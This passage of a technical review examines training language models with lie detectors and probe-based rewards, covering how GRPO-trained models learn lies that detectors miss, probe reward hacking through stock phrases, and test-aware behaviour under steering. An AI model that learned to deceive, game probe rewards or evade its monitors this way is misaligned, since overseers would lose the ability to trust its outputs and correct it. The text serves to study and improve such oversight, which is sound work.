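The formula fails because it assumes that the model can't learn which lies the detector misses. The detection rate t is an average over the lies in the dataset, but under GRPO the model writes its own lies and learns how each one scores. Suppose that, of its eight answers to a prompt, two are truthful, four are lies the detector catches, and two are lies it misses. If the reward model has learned the difference, these answers receive rewards of 1, −1 and 2 respectively, with an average of 0.25 across all eight. The truthful answers are then 0.75 above average, the caught lies 1.25 below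 it, and the missed lies 1.75 above it, so the update reinforces the missed lies more than the truthful answers. After many such updates, the model mostly tells lies of the kind the detector misses, and the detector's 70% success rate on the original lies no longer matters.

DPO has less opportunity to find these lies because it trains on two prewritten answers to each question, one truthful and one deceptive. From these pairs, it can easily learn how often the labels favour lies overall, but it is harder to learn which features let a lie pass. Its deception rate rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. With a TPR of 82%, the labels favoured the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model in the table lied in 15% of its answers.

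Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration, meaning that the model tries new answers during training. That is plausible, but GRPO also differs from DPO in using a separate reward model. Running DPO on pairs of the model's own newly generated answers would help separate the two explanations.

Exploration alone doesn't explain why GRPO produced honest models at high TPRs. An undetected lie always gets a higher reward than the truth, even if the detector misses only one lie in a hundred. But the reward model has to learn to recognize undetected lies from examples, and a detector with a high TPR leaves few of them. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, about 17,500 go undetected at a TPR of 70%, 5,900 at 90% and 600 at 99%.

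To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the true category of each answer instead of the noisy preference labels. At a TPR of 70%, it recognised about 55% of undetected lies, and the GRPO models trained with it lied in about 90% of their answers. At 88%, those figures fell to about 35% and 25%. The researchers doubt that the drop in recognition fully explains such a large drop in lying. This more accurate reward model also produced deceptive models up to a higher TPR than the ordinary one. The detection rate a developer needs therefore depends on how well the reward model learns, and a rate that is high enough with one reward model may be too low with a better one.

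### The effect of the KL penalty

The GRPO runs also used a KL penalty, weighted by β. In theory, the model that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so training to this optimum multiplies the odds of such a lie against the truth by e^(1/β). If the reference model gives undetected lies 10% of the time and the truth otherwise, β = 0.5 raises the share of lies to about 45%. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the odds grow about 22,000-fold and the model almost always lies.

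These figures show how quickly the protection weakens as β falls, but they aren't predictions, because real training stops short of this optimum and uses an imperfect reward model.

The experiments showed the same pattern at a true positive rate near 70%. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and that share fell as β rose. At the lowest β values, answers followed a single template, while answers at the default setting were varied and fluent. A developer therefore could not rely on odd-looking text to identify a deceptive model.

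β made much less difference at a TPR near 90%. Cundy and Gleave think the models stayed honest at that TPR mainly because the reward model had not learned to recognise the few undetected lies. DPO models trained at about the same TPR lied in fewer than 10% of their answers even at very low β.

### Lower scores from a fixed reader

Almost all the answers from the GRPO model with 93% deception scored below the threshold for being labelled as lies, but many scored well above the dataset's truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of these lies, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

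The number of false alarms is hard to judge from this comparison because the truthful answers came from the dataset, not the trained model, which gave only about seven truthful answers. The DPO model's answers scored clearly higher than the dataset's truthful answers, even though 85% of them were true, so lowering the threshold for that model would have flagged many honest answers. A developer who wants a lower threshold should therefore set it using truthful answers that the trained model wrote.

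Throughout the main experiments, the detector read the original model's activations. For the evaluation, the researchers ran the trained model's answers through the original model and scored the resulting activations with the detector. Training could not change how the detector scored a given text, as with the frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used for their rewards. The low scores therefore came from changes in what the model wrote. The main results don't show whether training also changed how the model represents deception internally.

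Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the choice of activations had affected the results. They fitted new probes to the trained 8B and 70B Llama models' own activations and measured about the same rates of undetected deception as with the original probes.

Refitting a probe often helps when training has shifted the activations, but it did not help here, probably because the new probes were trained on the same DolusChat answers as the old ones, while the models had learned to tell different lies. A developer would probably need labelled examples of those lies to catch them.

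In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues that models have difficulty hiding information from probes during ordinary reinforcement learning, because they need their existing representations for other tasks. But a model can keep all its representations and still learn to write lies that a particular probe misses, as the GRPO models did.

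### Results on larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty automatically so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model. Detectors with a TPR of at least 90% again led to mostly honest models, except at the smallest sizes. At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. The improvement with size was statistically robust only at TPRs of 80% or more.

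Larger models also lied less before any of this training. The smallest gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, and the largest less than 20% of the time. Across the experiments, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. At TPRs up to 80%, larger reward models learned that preference better, which should have produced more lying, but the larger reference models' greater honesty offset this. At high TPRs, the larger models still ended up with less undetected deception than their reference models, so their lower starting rates don't fully explain the result.

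In the follow-up, deception rose more gradually as the TPR fell, without the sudden jump seen in the first study. The follow-up suggests that the different KL control and a shorter training run for the reward model are the most likely causes of the difference. The exact TPR at which GRPO starts to produce deception therefore depends on the set-up.

The first study may also have undercounted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared its instructions for the GPT-4o judge with a stricter version that counts misleading omissions as deception. On answers from an 8B model trained at a TPR of 70%, the deception rate was 57.5% with the original instructions and 74.0% with the stricter ones. The labels differed on 33 answers, and a human who could not see either label agreed with the stricter version on 28 of them. The gap was much smaller for the model before this training (23.5% against 30.0%),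 so the original instructions missed more lies in the model that had been under pressure to deceive.

### Testing the recommendations

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, a training method with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and separate monitoring with a held-out detector.

The two studies' results at high TPRs are consistent, but only for detectors trained on the same kind of lies as those in the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. At a TPR of 90%, the detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on MASK, a set of questions that pressure the model to lie, flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. The resulting models were about as honest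 as before because expensive labellers corrected the false alarms. However, checking half of all truthful answers removes most of the savings.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged answer without checking it. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test, it worked about as well as the full method up to a true positive rate of 90%. Above that, deception rose again, possibly because the reward model learned more about the detector from the false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise, even when the detector flagged about half of all truthful answers.

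More seriously, a detector can have a high TPR on one kind of lie and miss another. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own deceptive answers, usually by instructing them to deceive. The detectors ranked an instructed lie above the truthful answer to the same question 90% to 100% of the time. For lies the models told without instruction, the figure was 53% to 72%, where 50% is chance. At the working threshold, the detector caught 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

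By the earlier formula, a lie detected 9% of the time is worth 1.73, well above the value of the truth. A developer who measured the TPR on instructed lies could therefore meet the 90% recommendation and still reward spontaneous lying. The spontaneous lies were few (271 and 122) and often subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as openly as the truthful answer, so doubtful labels may explain part of the gap. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, report a similar weakness in detectors they trained on models' own lies. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors barely did better than a model prompted to spot lies.

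The advice to limit exploration is based only on the first study, since the follow-up did not test DPO. Following it also means giving up methods like GRPO, which usually train models better. DPO's deception rate of up to 25% is close to the original model's 22%, so at the lower TPRs DPO mainly avoided making the model more deceptive.

The evidence for a strong KL penalty is better, provided the reference model is honest. If the reference model already lies, the penalty helps preserve the lying. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers will keep the penalty strong, because recent training of reasoning models uses ever lower penalty coefficients (β). The follow-up is somewhat reassuring on this point, because its models' KL divergence from their reference models was twice that of Olmo 3 in its final reinforcement learning run.

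Neither study tested the last recommendation with an independent kind of detector. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted missed about as many lies as the originals, so a second probe trained on the same examples may add little. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that reads the text would outperform probes on DolusChat, where the prompt contains the facts that expose each lie. They want to test probes where the relevant information is hidden from such monitors.

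In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the first study, Cundy stressed that developers need good validation to know whether such training is working. SOLiD alone does not provide this, because it sends only flagged answers to the expensive labellers and so never measures how many lies the detector misses. A developer could estimate this by having those labellers also check a random sample of the trained model's unflagged answers. If a sample of 300 contains no lies, the developer can be about 95% confident that lies make up less than 1% of the unflagged answers.

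## Rewarding a model with probes on a frozen copy

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the lie detector influenced training only through the labels it helped produce. Prasad and colleagues instead used probe scores as the reward, and called the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They applied it to hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims, in long answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. Checking such claims usually takes a strong model with web search. They estimate that for the first 300 training steps, the search fees alone would have been about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

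### From a long answer to a reward

The prompts were roughly 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the checkable claims and looked them up. The average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 42 were supported, 15 unsupported and 8 unsettled.

For each unsupported claim, Gemma chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a short continuation carrying out that choice. Gemini graded these interventions too. The original model maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections succeeded.

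The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes on the original model's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Finding claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Choosing claims to reconsider |
| Correction | Whether a correction replaces the error with something true | Reward |
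| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the actual error | Reward |

None of them is a simple linear probe. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three are attention probes.

During training, the model writes long answers, and the localisation and classification probes pick out claims whose estimated chance of being unsupported is at least 70%. The model then writes 32 interventions for each claim in a separate context. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes these interventions, and the correction or retraction probe scores them from the copy's activations. Training makes an intervention more likely if it scored better than the others for the same claim. The long answers themselves earn no reward. The run lasted 360 steps, with 32,768 interventions per step.

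### Why the scores must be calibrated

A probe only has to rank interventions correctly to pick the best one. When its score is used as a reward, the size of the score matters too, because the model learns to trade one option against another. A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the interventions it scores 0.7 succeed.

RLFR multiplies the score of a retraction by 0.65 to make a successful correction worth more by comparison. A retraction with a score of 0.9 therefore earns a reward of 0.585. With a calibrated correction probe, attempting a correction instead gives a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 58.5%. If the probe overstated every chance by 20 percentage points, its AUC would be the same, but the model would learn to attempt a correction whenever the chance of success exceeded 38.5%.

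Prasad and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes on held-out examples and found the probes reasonably well calibrated. The way they trained the probes could easily have made them miscalibrated, because it gave successful corrections double weight. In a perfectly fitted probe, this would double the predicted odds, so a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would appear as 33% (1 to 2). They checked calibration on the original model's text, but the scores may become too optimistic as the model's training continues, because training favours interventions with high scores, including those the probe overrates.

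Calibration matters in a different way if a developer subtracts a reading from an existing reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) treat a probe or SAE score as an estimate of log c(y), where c(y) measures how strongly a response y shows an unwanted trait. If the reward accidentally contains log c(y), ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β favours the trait by a factor of c(y)^(1/β), and subtracting log c(y) cancels this factor exactly. Subtracting a score twice as large would train the model to avoid the trait. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues added traits such as overconfidence to 5% of the training data, and subtracting the score substantially reduced those traits.

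### Keeping the text legible and on topic

The reward probes predict only whether an intervention resolves the error. A model could therefore score well with text that nobody would want to read. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma judge the interventions in writing as well, and combined its judgements with the probe scores:

- Illegible, badly formatted or overlong text gets −0.2.
- Text that is too vague, or that mentions the fact-checking exercise, gets 0.
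- Text that does something other than the action the model chose gets 0.
- Anything else gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 and scaled down for retractions.

A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so the reward also has a term that keeps the two in balance. Before scaling a retraction's score, the researchers subtract λ, which they update at each step:

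λ_new = λ + 0.2(r − 0.4)

Here r is the current share of retractions and 0.4 is the target. If 60% of interventions are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and retracting earns less reward. The model did learn to retract errors before it learned to correct them. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the errors the probes had caught and corrected 3% of them. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

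However, the rules never reward the model for maintaining a claim. Before training, it maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged, but it maintained almost none afterwards. The reward probes could not be expected to discourage this change, because they were trained only on interventions on unsupported claims.

### What the 58% consists of

With every part of the system running, hallucinations fell by 58%. The full results show where the reduction came from:

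| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, answering normally | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the errors those interventions resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from the trained model's ordinary answers. They are a side effect, since training rewarded the interventions and not the answers. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the 10 points did not come from saying less.

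The 35-point reduction arises because the model continues writing after each inserted correction or retraction, and the text that follows contains fewer errors. Much of the reduction needs no training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the original model's interventions produced a 24.9-point reduction in the same way.

The last 13 points are a net figure. The interventions resolved about 3.1 errors per answer, but the model also withdrew or altered about 0.9 true claims, which the calculation counts as new errors. A retraction counts as a success even though it doesn't give the reader the correct fact. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. In one of these, the model wrote that it had never heard of the legal case it was describing, then kept retracting its own statements about it.

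Reinforcement learning improved results beyond what training on the labelled data alone achieved. Supervised fine-tuning on the interventions used to train the reward probes gave a total reduction of 39% and did not improve ordinary answers, although the researchers evaluated that model with only one seed.

A more serious concern is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If it tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported, the probes will learn to do the same, training will reward the model for withdrawing such claims, and this will show up as improvement in the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which would probably reveal frequent errors, but grading the final answers with an independent fact-checker would be a stronger test.

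### Whether the reward probes still work on the trained model

Developers would rather not run the frozen copy alongside the trained model in deployment, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes could select good interventions from the trained model's own activations. The model wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim. The researchers kept those that took the more common action, then used the probe to pick the highest-scoring one.

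The chosen interventions resolved 55.5% of the errors when the probes used the original model's activations and 55.3% when they used the trained model's. The paper describes this as a comparison on one seed, but its full results list three seeds, with a difference below one percentage point in each.

This is encouraging, but the test could have missed some damage. A single intervention from the trained model, with no selection, resolved 52% of the errors, so even a much worse ranking might have lowered the result by only a few points. The probes may contribute somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because the vote also shifts the choice towards corrections, which are harder.

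The test also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they are still calibrated or whether an old threshold would work. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning can teach models to bluff, used a probe fitted to the original model to predict whether a problem's answer could be derived, with positive scores meaning that it could. In ten runs where the trained model's behaviour collapsed, the probe still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its average score on problems without a derivable answer had risen to between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the threshold. Those runs did not use the probe as a reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can cause such a shift.

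### Comparing the classification probe before and after

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation. On the trained model's answers, with interventions inserted, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the true positive rate. The lower figures don't by themselves show that the probe got worse, because precision and recall, unlike AUC, depend on the threshold, here a strict 0.7.

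A rough calculation shows what an undamaged probe should achieve at that threshold. Assume that the scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.94 then means that their averages lie 2.2 standard deviations apart. The original data contained 0.35 unsupported claims for every supported one. If a claim scores x standard deviations above the average supported claim, the log odds that it is unsupported are

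ln 0.35 + 2.2x − 2.2²/2

A calibrated probe flags the claim when these log odds reach ln(0.7/0.3), which happens at x = 1.96. About 59% of unsupported claims and 2.5% of supported ones lie above that point, so recall should be about 0.59 and precision about 0.89. The measured figures are close to these values, although real scores may not follow bell curves.

Between validation and use, the probe's inputs also changed from the original model's activations to the trained model's, and from claim boundaries supplied by Gemini to boundaries supplied by the localisation probe. If the localisation probe misses a claim, recall falls however good the classifier is, so lower recall in use would not show that training had damaged the probe.

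The original model went through the same pipeline, so its results help separate these explanations. Before training, recall was already 0.62, both on ordinary answers and on answers with inserted interventions. After training, it was 0.61 on ordinary answers and 0.56 on those with interventions. Training may therefore have contributed to the drop of a few points, either by changing the activations or by leaving errors that are harder to detect. The classification probe's score was never part of the reward, so these results do not test optimising against that probe.

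### What freezing the copy prevents

For a response y to a prompt x, the probe contributes f(a₀(x, y)) to the reward, where a₀ is the frozen copy's activation and f is the probe. The trained model's weights affect this score only through y, so the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score. If the activations came from the model being trained, the score could drift as the weights change, and training could reward that drift. Using a frozen copy removes this risk but requires one extra pass through a model for each response.

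Prasad and colleagues conclude more broadly that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". Their experiment can't establish this, because the probes read a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations couldn't increase its reward. To compare the two, they would have to repeat the run with probes on the model being trained. They also accept that longer training might lead to evasion.

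### Text that misleads the copy

A probe on a frozen copy can still misclassify text, and the model can learn to write text that it misclassifies. The GRPO models trained with lie detectors learned to write lies that the detectors missed. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", apparently because that opening earned high rewards whatever followed.

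In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) show that rewarding a model with a probe can go badly even when the probe is accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether the solution was correct. Choosing the best of 16 solutions by probe score raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

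They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier checkpoint, every response eventually used stock phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step". Such phrasing had been moderately correlated with correctness (0.32) in the model that supplied the probe's training data, but after this run the correlation was almost zero (0.03). One response used this style to present a calculation that came to 84 when the target was 25.

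Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the frozen copy from the latest checkpoint each round, so changes in the activations may have contributed. But the stock phrases show that the model had also changed its text to suit the probe.

Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. RLFR has no such check, since its written judgements cover form and specificity but not truth. It had far more labelled examples, a learning rate ten times lower and a stronger KL penalty, though after 192 steps the penalty measured divergence from a partly trained version of the model. No experiment has shown which of these differences mattered.

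### Frozen scores as a filter or a small penalty

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, combined a frozen probe with an exact check from the start. They wanted reasoning models to stop writing once the models had settled on an answer. They interrupted the original model after each step, made it answer immediately, and labeled every step after the first correct forced answer as padding. A probe on the frozen model predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 across four tasks.

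During GRPO, a response kept its reward for correctness only if its average padding score was below a threshold. Otherwise, both its reward and its effect on the update were set to zero. A response that fooled the probe therefore got no reward unless its answer was also correct.

On programming problems, the share of responses that the probe flagged as padded fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe scores rated 73% of the new responses free of padding, up from 49%. In pairwise comparisons, however, a judge found the ordinary GRPO model's response more padded only 57% of the time. A penalty on length alone made the responses shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

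Parekh and Goyal also tested the original probe against fresh labels from forced answers, and its AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training. That is higher than its validation score of 0.928, so these examples were probably easier. A new probe fitted to the trained model flagged 6.9% of responses, close to the original's 7.6%. These results are better evidence against evasion than RLFR's, but they come from one run per condition. The final model solved 18.3% of the 131 problems, about four fewer than the 21.4% solved with ordinary GRPO.

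A much weaker probe may still be useful if its score has little weight. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained models to answer questions from supplied passages. Their small classifier estimated the risk of hallucination, H, from the size of the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It had an AUC of only 0.76 on the general-knowledge questions used to develop it. The reward was

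R = F1 − 0.08·H

where F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. On Qwen3-8B, 21% of answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the best competing system.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the individual scores mattered by shuffling them among the responses in each batch. Recall of the relevant evidence fell from 48% to 38%, below the 44% achieved without the classifier. But F1 was still higher with shuffled scores than with no classifier (46.2 against 44.4), so part of the gain in F1 may have come from noise or from the penalty's general effect. The researchers did not report hallucination rates for these control runs, so it is unknown how much the classifier contributed to the reduction in hallucinations.

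This reward may also not have been fully frozen. The classifier and the main model's weights stayed fixed, but the trained models used small sets of added weights that alter the attention heads. Jia and colleagues don't say whether they switched these off for scoring. If they left them on, the model could change its score without changing its text.

The reward can also penalise a model for admitting that evidence is missing. In one of their examples, the model was asked how a Russian grand duke's wife had died and answered "not mentioned", which was true of the passages it had selected. The classifier gave this answer a high hallucination risk, which lowered the reward. The penalty is small at a weight of 0.08, but raising the weight to reduce hallucinations further would also push the model harder towards guessing.

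## Finding out why a reading changed after training

If a deception probe's average score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 during a training run, the model may be lying less. It may also be telling lies that the probe never learned to recognise, or telling the same lies with different activations. If the test set is small, the fall could be due to chance. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the score alone can't show which one is right.

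### Four measurements on the same examples

The developer should first confirm that the trained model loaded correctly. In 2026, a team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B and got exactly the same probe scores at four checkpoints. The weight names didn't match, so the software had ignored the fine-tuning without showing an error. The team had tested the original model every time and lost about ten hours of evaluation work. Running one input through the original and fine-tuned models and comparing their outputs catches this mistake. In this case, the largest difference between their output scores was 0.000 before the repair and 0.654 after it.

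Next, the developer needs examples with labels that don't come from a probe. For example, a person can read replies for toxicity, and hidden tests can show whether a program works. The examples should include both texts stored from before training and new responses from the trained model. Any change in the scores on the stored texts must come from the change in weights. The developer can also score the new responses on a frozen copy of the original model to separate changes in the model's writing from changes in its activations.

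The developer then compares the original probe, a held-out probe, a retrained probe and the rate of the behaviour. Testing the original probe shows whether it still works as a monitor. The held-out probe, fitted on separate data before training, helps show whether training affected the original probe specifically. If only the original probe got worse, training probably moved the activations along its weight vector. If both got worse by about the same amount, the activations probably changed more broadly.

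The retrained probe shows whether a linear classifier can still find the distinction, but it can also fail because its labelled examples are too few or badly chosen. To check for this, the developer can fit another probe to the *original* model's activations on the same examples. If that probe also fails, the problem is the examples rather than the training.

### Five patterns and what to do next

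| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have shifted, but the original probe ranks examples as well as before | Training moved both classes along the probe's direction | Reset the threshold on harmless examples, then measure the true positive rate |
| The original probe fails and a retrained probe works | The distinction now lies along a different direction | Switch to the retrained probe, and check for evasion if the original probe influenced training |
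| Both fail and the behaviour persists | The labelled examples don't cover the new form of the behaviour, or a linear probe can no longer read it at that layer | Label the model's own recent responses and refit, then try other layers and monitors that read text |
| Both fail and the behaviour is rare | The behaviour may have improved, but there are too few positive examples to judge the probes | Collect more positive examples and test the probes on stored texts |
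| The reading persists, but behaviour no longer follows it | The model still represents the property without acting on it, or the behavioural test misses the behaviour | Vary the behavioural test, then intervene on the direction |

It makes sense to look for a shifted threshold first, because it is common after ordinary fine-tuning and cheap to repair.

If the original probe fails and a retrained one works, the developer's response should depend on whether the original probe influenced training. If the model was only fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the developer can replace the probe. If training penalised the probe's score, the developer also needs to know whether the behaviour fell along with the score. If it didn't, the model has learned to evade the probe, and putting the retrained probe into the next run's objective could teach the model to evade that one too.

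When both probes fail and the behaviour persists, the retrained probe may only have lacked relevant examples, so the model hasn't necessarily hidden the information. This probably happened with the Llama models trained with lie detectors. Refitting the probe on a few hundred of the model's own new lies would test this explanation.

The last pattern can mean that the model has improved, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should still represent them as harmful. But the behavioural test may also have missed a harmful change, as the default test of Qwen3.5-9B did, so the developer should vary the test before concluding that the model is better.

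### What a retrained probe can't show

A high AUC from a retrained probe shows only that the activations contain information about the property. It does not show that the model uses that information or is still misbehaving. An honest model has to understand deception to summarise a crime novel or to notice that someone else is lying. Qwen3-14B still clearly represented the difference between honesty and deception after its honesty training. Only the independent measure of behaviour can distinguish this case from evasion.

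Researchers need an intervention to show that a model uses the information. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes one that Anthropic carried out on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and those on a sentence announcing a real one.

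Steering the model away from these directions made it mention being tested less often. With some of the directions, it also took misaligned actions in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most settings gave 0% to 5%. Random directions had neither effect, so general damage from steering is an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that the directions influenced behaviour, but not why. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the highest rate of misaligned actions under steering was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%.

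### How many examples an AUC needs

AUC compares every positive example with every negative one, so 100 of each give 10,000 comparisons. That sounds like a lot of data, but each example appears in 100 of the comparisons, and one unusual example can change them all. If a probe is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC with m positive and n negative examples is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12·m·n))

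With 100 of each, this is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041.

| Examples per class | Standard error when guessing | Range containing 95% of guessing results |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.082 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 800 | 0.014 | 0.472 to 0.528 |

An AUC of 0.528 on 100 examples per class is only 0.7 standard errors above 0.5, and a probe that was guessing would score at least that high about a quarter of the time. With about 800 examples per class, 0.528 would be at the edge of the range expected from guessing. Even then, a probe whose true AUC was 0.528 would score above that range only about half the time. A researcher would need about 1,700 examples per class for an 80% chance of detecting such a probe.

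The number of examples in the rarer class limits the precision. With 11 positive examples, the standard error is 0.093 with 89 negatives and only falls to 0.087 with millions. This is why the table of patterns includes the advice to collect positives when a behaviour has become rare, as toxic replies did in the preference-training experiment.

The formula applies to a probe that is guessing. To compare two working probes, a researcher can repeatedly resample the test examples with replacement and compute both AUCs on each sample. The spread of the differences in AUC shows how much of the gap could come from the choice of examples. Using the same samples for both probes matters because an example that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

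### Did Qwen learn something its probes missed?

In a 2026 forum post, the team that had had trouble loading its Qwen3.6-27B checkpoints reported that training had taught the model something the team's probes could not detect. The team had chosen preference pairs for DPO using two probes, one fitted to detect hallucinations and the other weak reasoning. The preferred response in each pair scored lower on both probes. Training ran for 200 steps, and the team tested the probes on held-out pairs at the start and every 20 steps.

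The original hallucination probe's AUC stayed at about 0.50 throughout training. The AUC of new probes fitted to each checkpoint rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The team concluded that the model had learned along a direction orthogonal to the original probes, and that the learning had sped up in the second half of training, with a slope 2.6 times as steep.

The report's conclusion depends on the number of held-out pairs, which it doesn't give. With 100 examples per class, every AUC from the new probes would fall well inside the range expected from guessing. With 800, the first and last would lie at opposite edges of that range, equally far from 0.5. The rise at every checkpoint is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model tested on the same pairs, so chance errors would also tend to change smoothly. Resampling the pairs would show whether the total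 rise of 0.056 is larger than chance would produce.

The evidence for acceleration is weaker still. According to the report's own figures, the AUC rose by 0.026 in the first 100 steps and by 0.030 in the last 100, about 1.15 times as much.

A larger sample wouldn't solve another problem. The original hallucination probe was already at chance level, about 0.50, before DPO began, so training can't have caused its failure. A new probe fitted to the untrained model was also at chance, within plausible error. This fits none of the five patterns and suggests that something was wrong with the test itself, such as the labels or the token position. The reasoning probe's reading was about 0.34. If this is also an AUC, and not an artifact of a tiny sample, then reversing that probe's scores would give 0.66, which is better than any of the new probes.

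The behavioural tests were inconclusive because they used only 25 examples per task. At that size, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The team acknowledges that the final AUC might be noise and that they don't know whether the model's behaviour got better or worse. Their advice to fit a new probe after any training that used the old one is still sound.

### When no independent label exists

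People can check a reply for toxicity fairly easily by reading it. Whether a model *intends* to deceive is harder to check because it depends on the model's internal state, and the same false sentence could be a lie or a mistake. Without independent labels, most of the diagnostic procedure stops working because the developer can't compute an AUC, fit a reliable new probe or measure how often the behaviour occurs.

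Gerard Boxo uses this problem to argue against relying on deception probes without a deeper understanding of the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to directly solving safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Boxo argues that pragmatic tools only postpone the hard work of understanding the model. A developer can use a probe without understanding the model's internal reasoning, but may need that understanding to find out whether the probe works.

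Boxo finds a problem with each way researchers produce labelled examples of deception. If they instruct a model to deceive, a probe may learn to detect the effects of the instruction. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. The trained model's answers may also differ from a normal model's in length or style, which makes it hard to decide what score should count as suspicious. Boxo does not object to probes for jailbreaks, where the text is enough to settle the label, and he accepts that extensive behavioural tests may be good enough for deception.

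Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues support the worry about instructions, since the lie detectors they tested did much worse on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones.

One commenter replied to Boxo that more ambitious methods also need behavioural evidence, because current ones, such as labelled SAE features, give incomplete explanations too. This is true, but it shows only that the more ambitious methods have the same problem.

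Researchers can test a reading without knowing whether it is correct in any single case. If a reading tracks a hidden state, it should be higher in situations where the state is more likely. Changing the reading should also change the behaviour that the state is supposed to cause. Psychologists test measures of anxiety in much the same way, without observing anxiety directly.

This answers part of the objection. Such tests can show that a reading rises and falls with the hidden state on average, but they can't show what share of real cases the reading misses, so a developer can't use them to set the threshold. They also work only if the state varies. If a model intended to deceive in every test, researchers would have nothing to compare.

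### Translating activations into text

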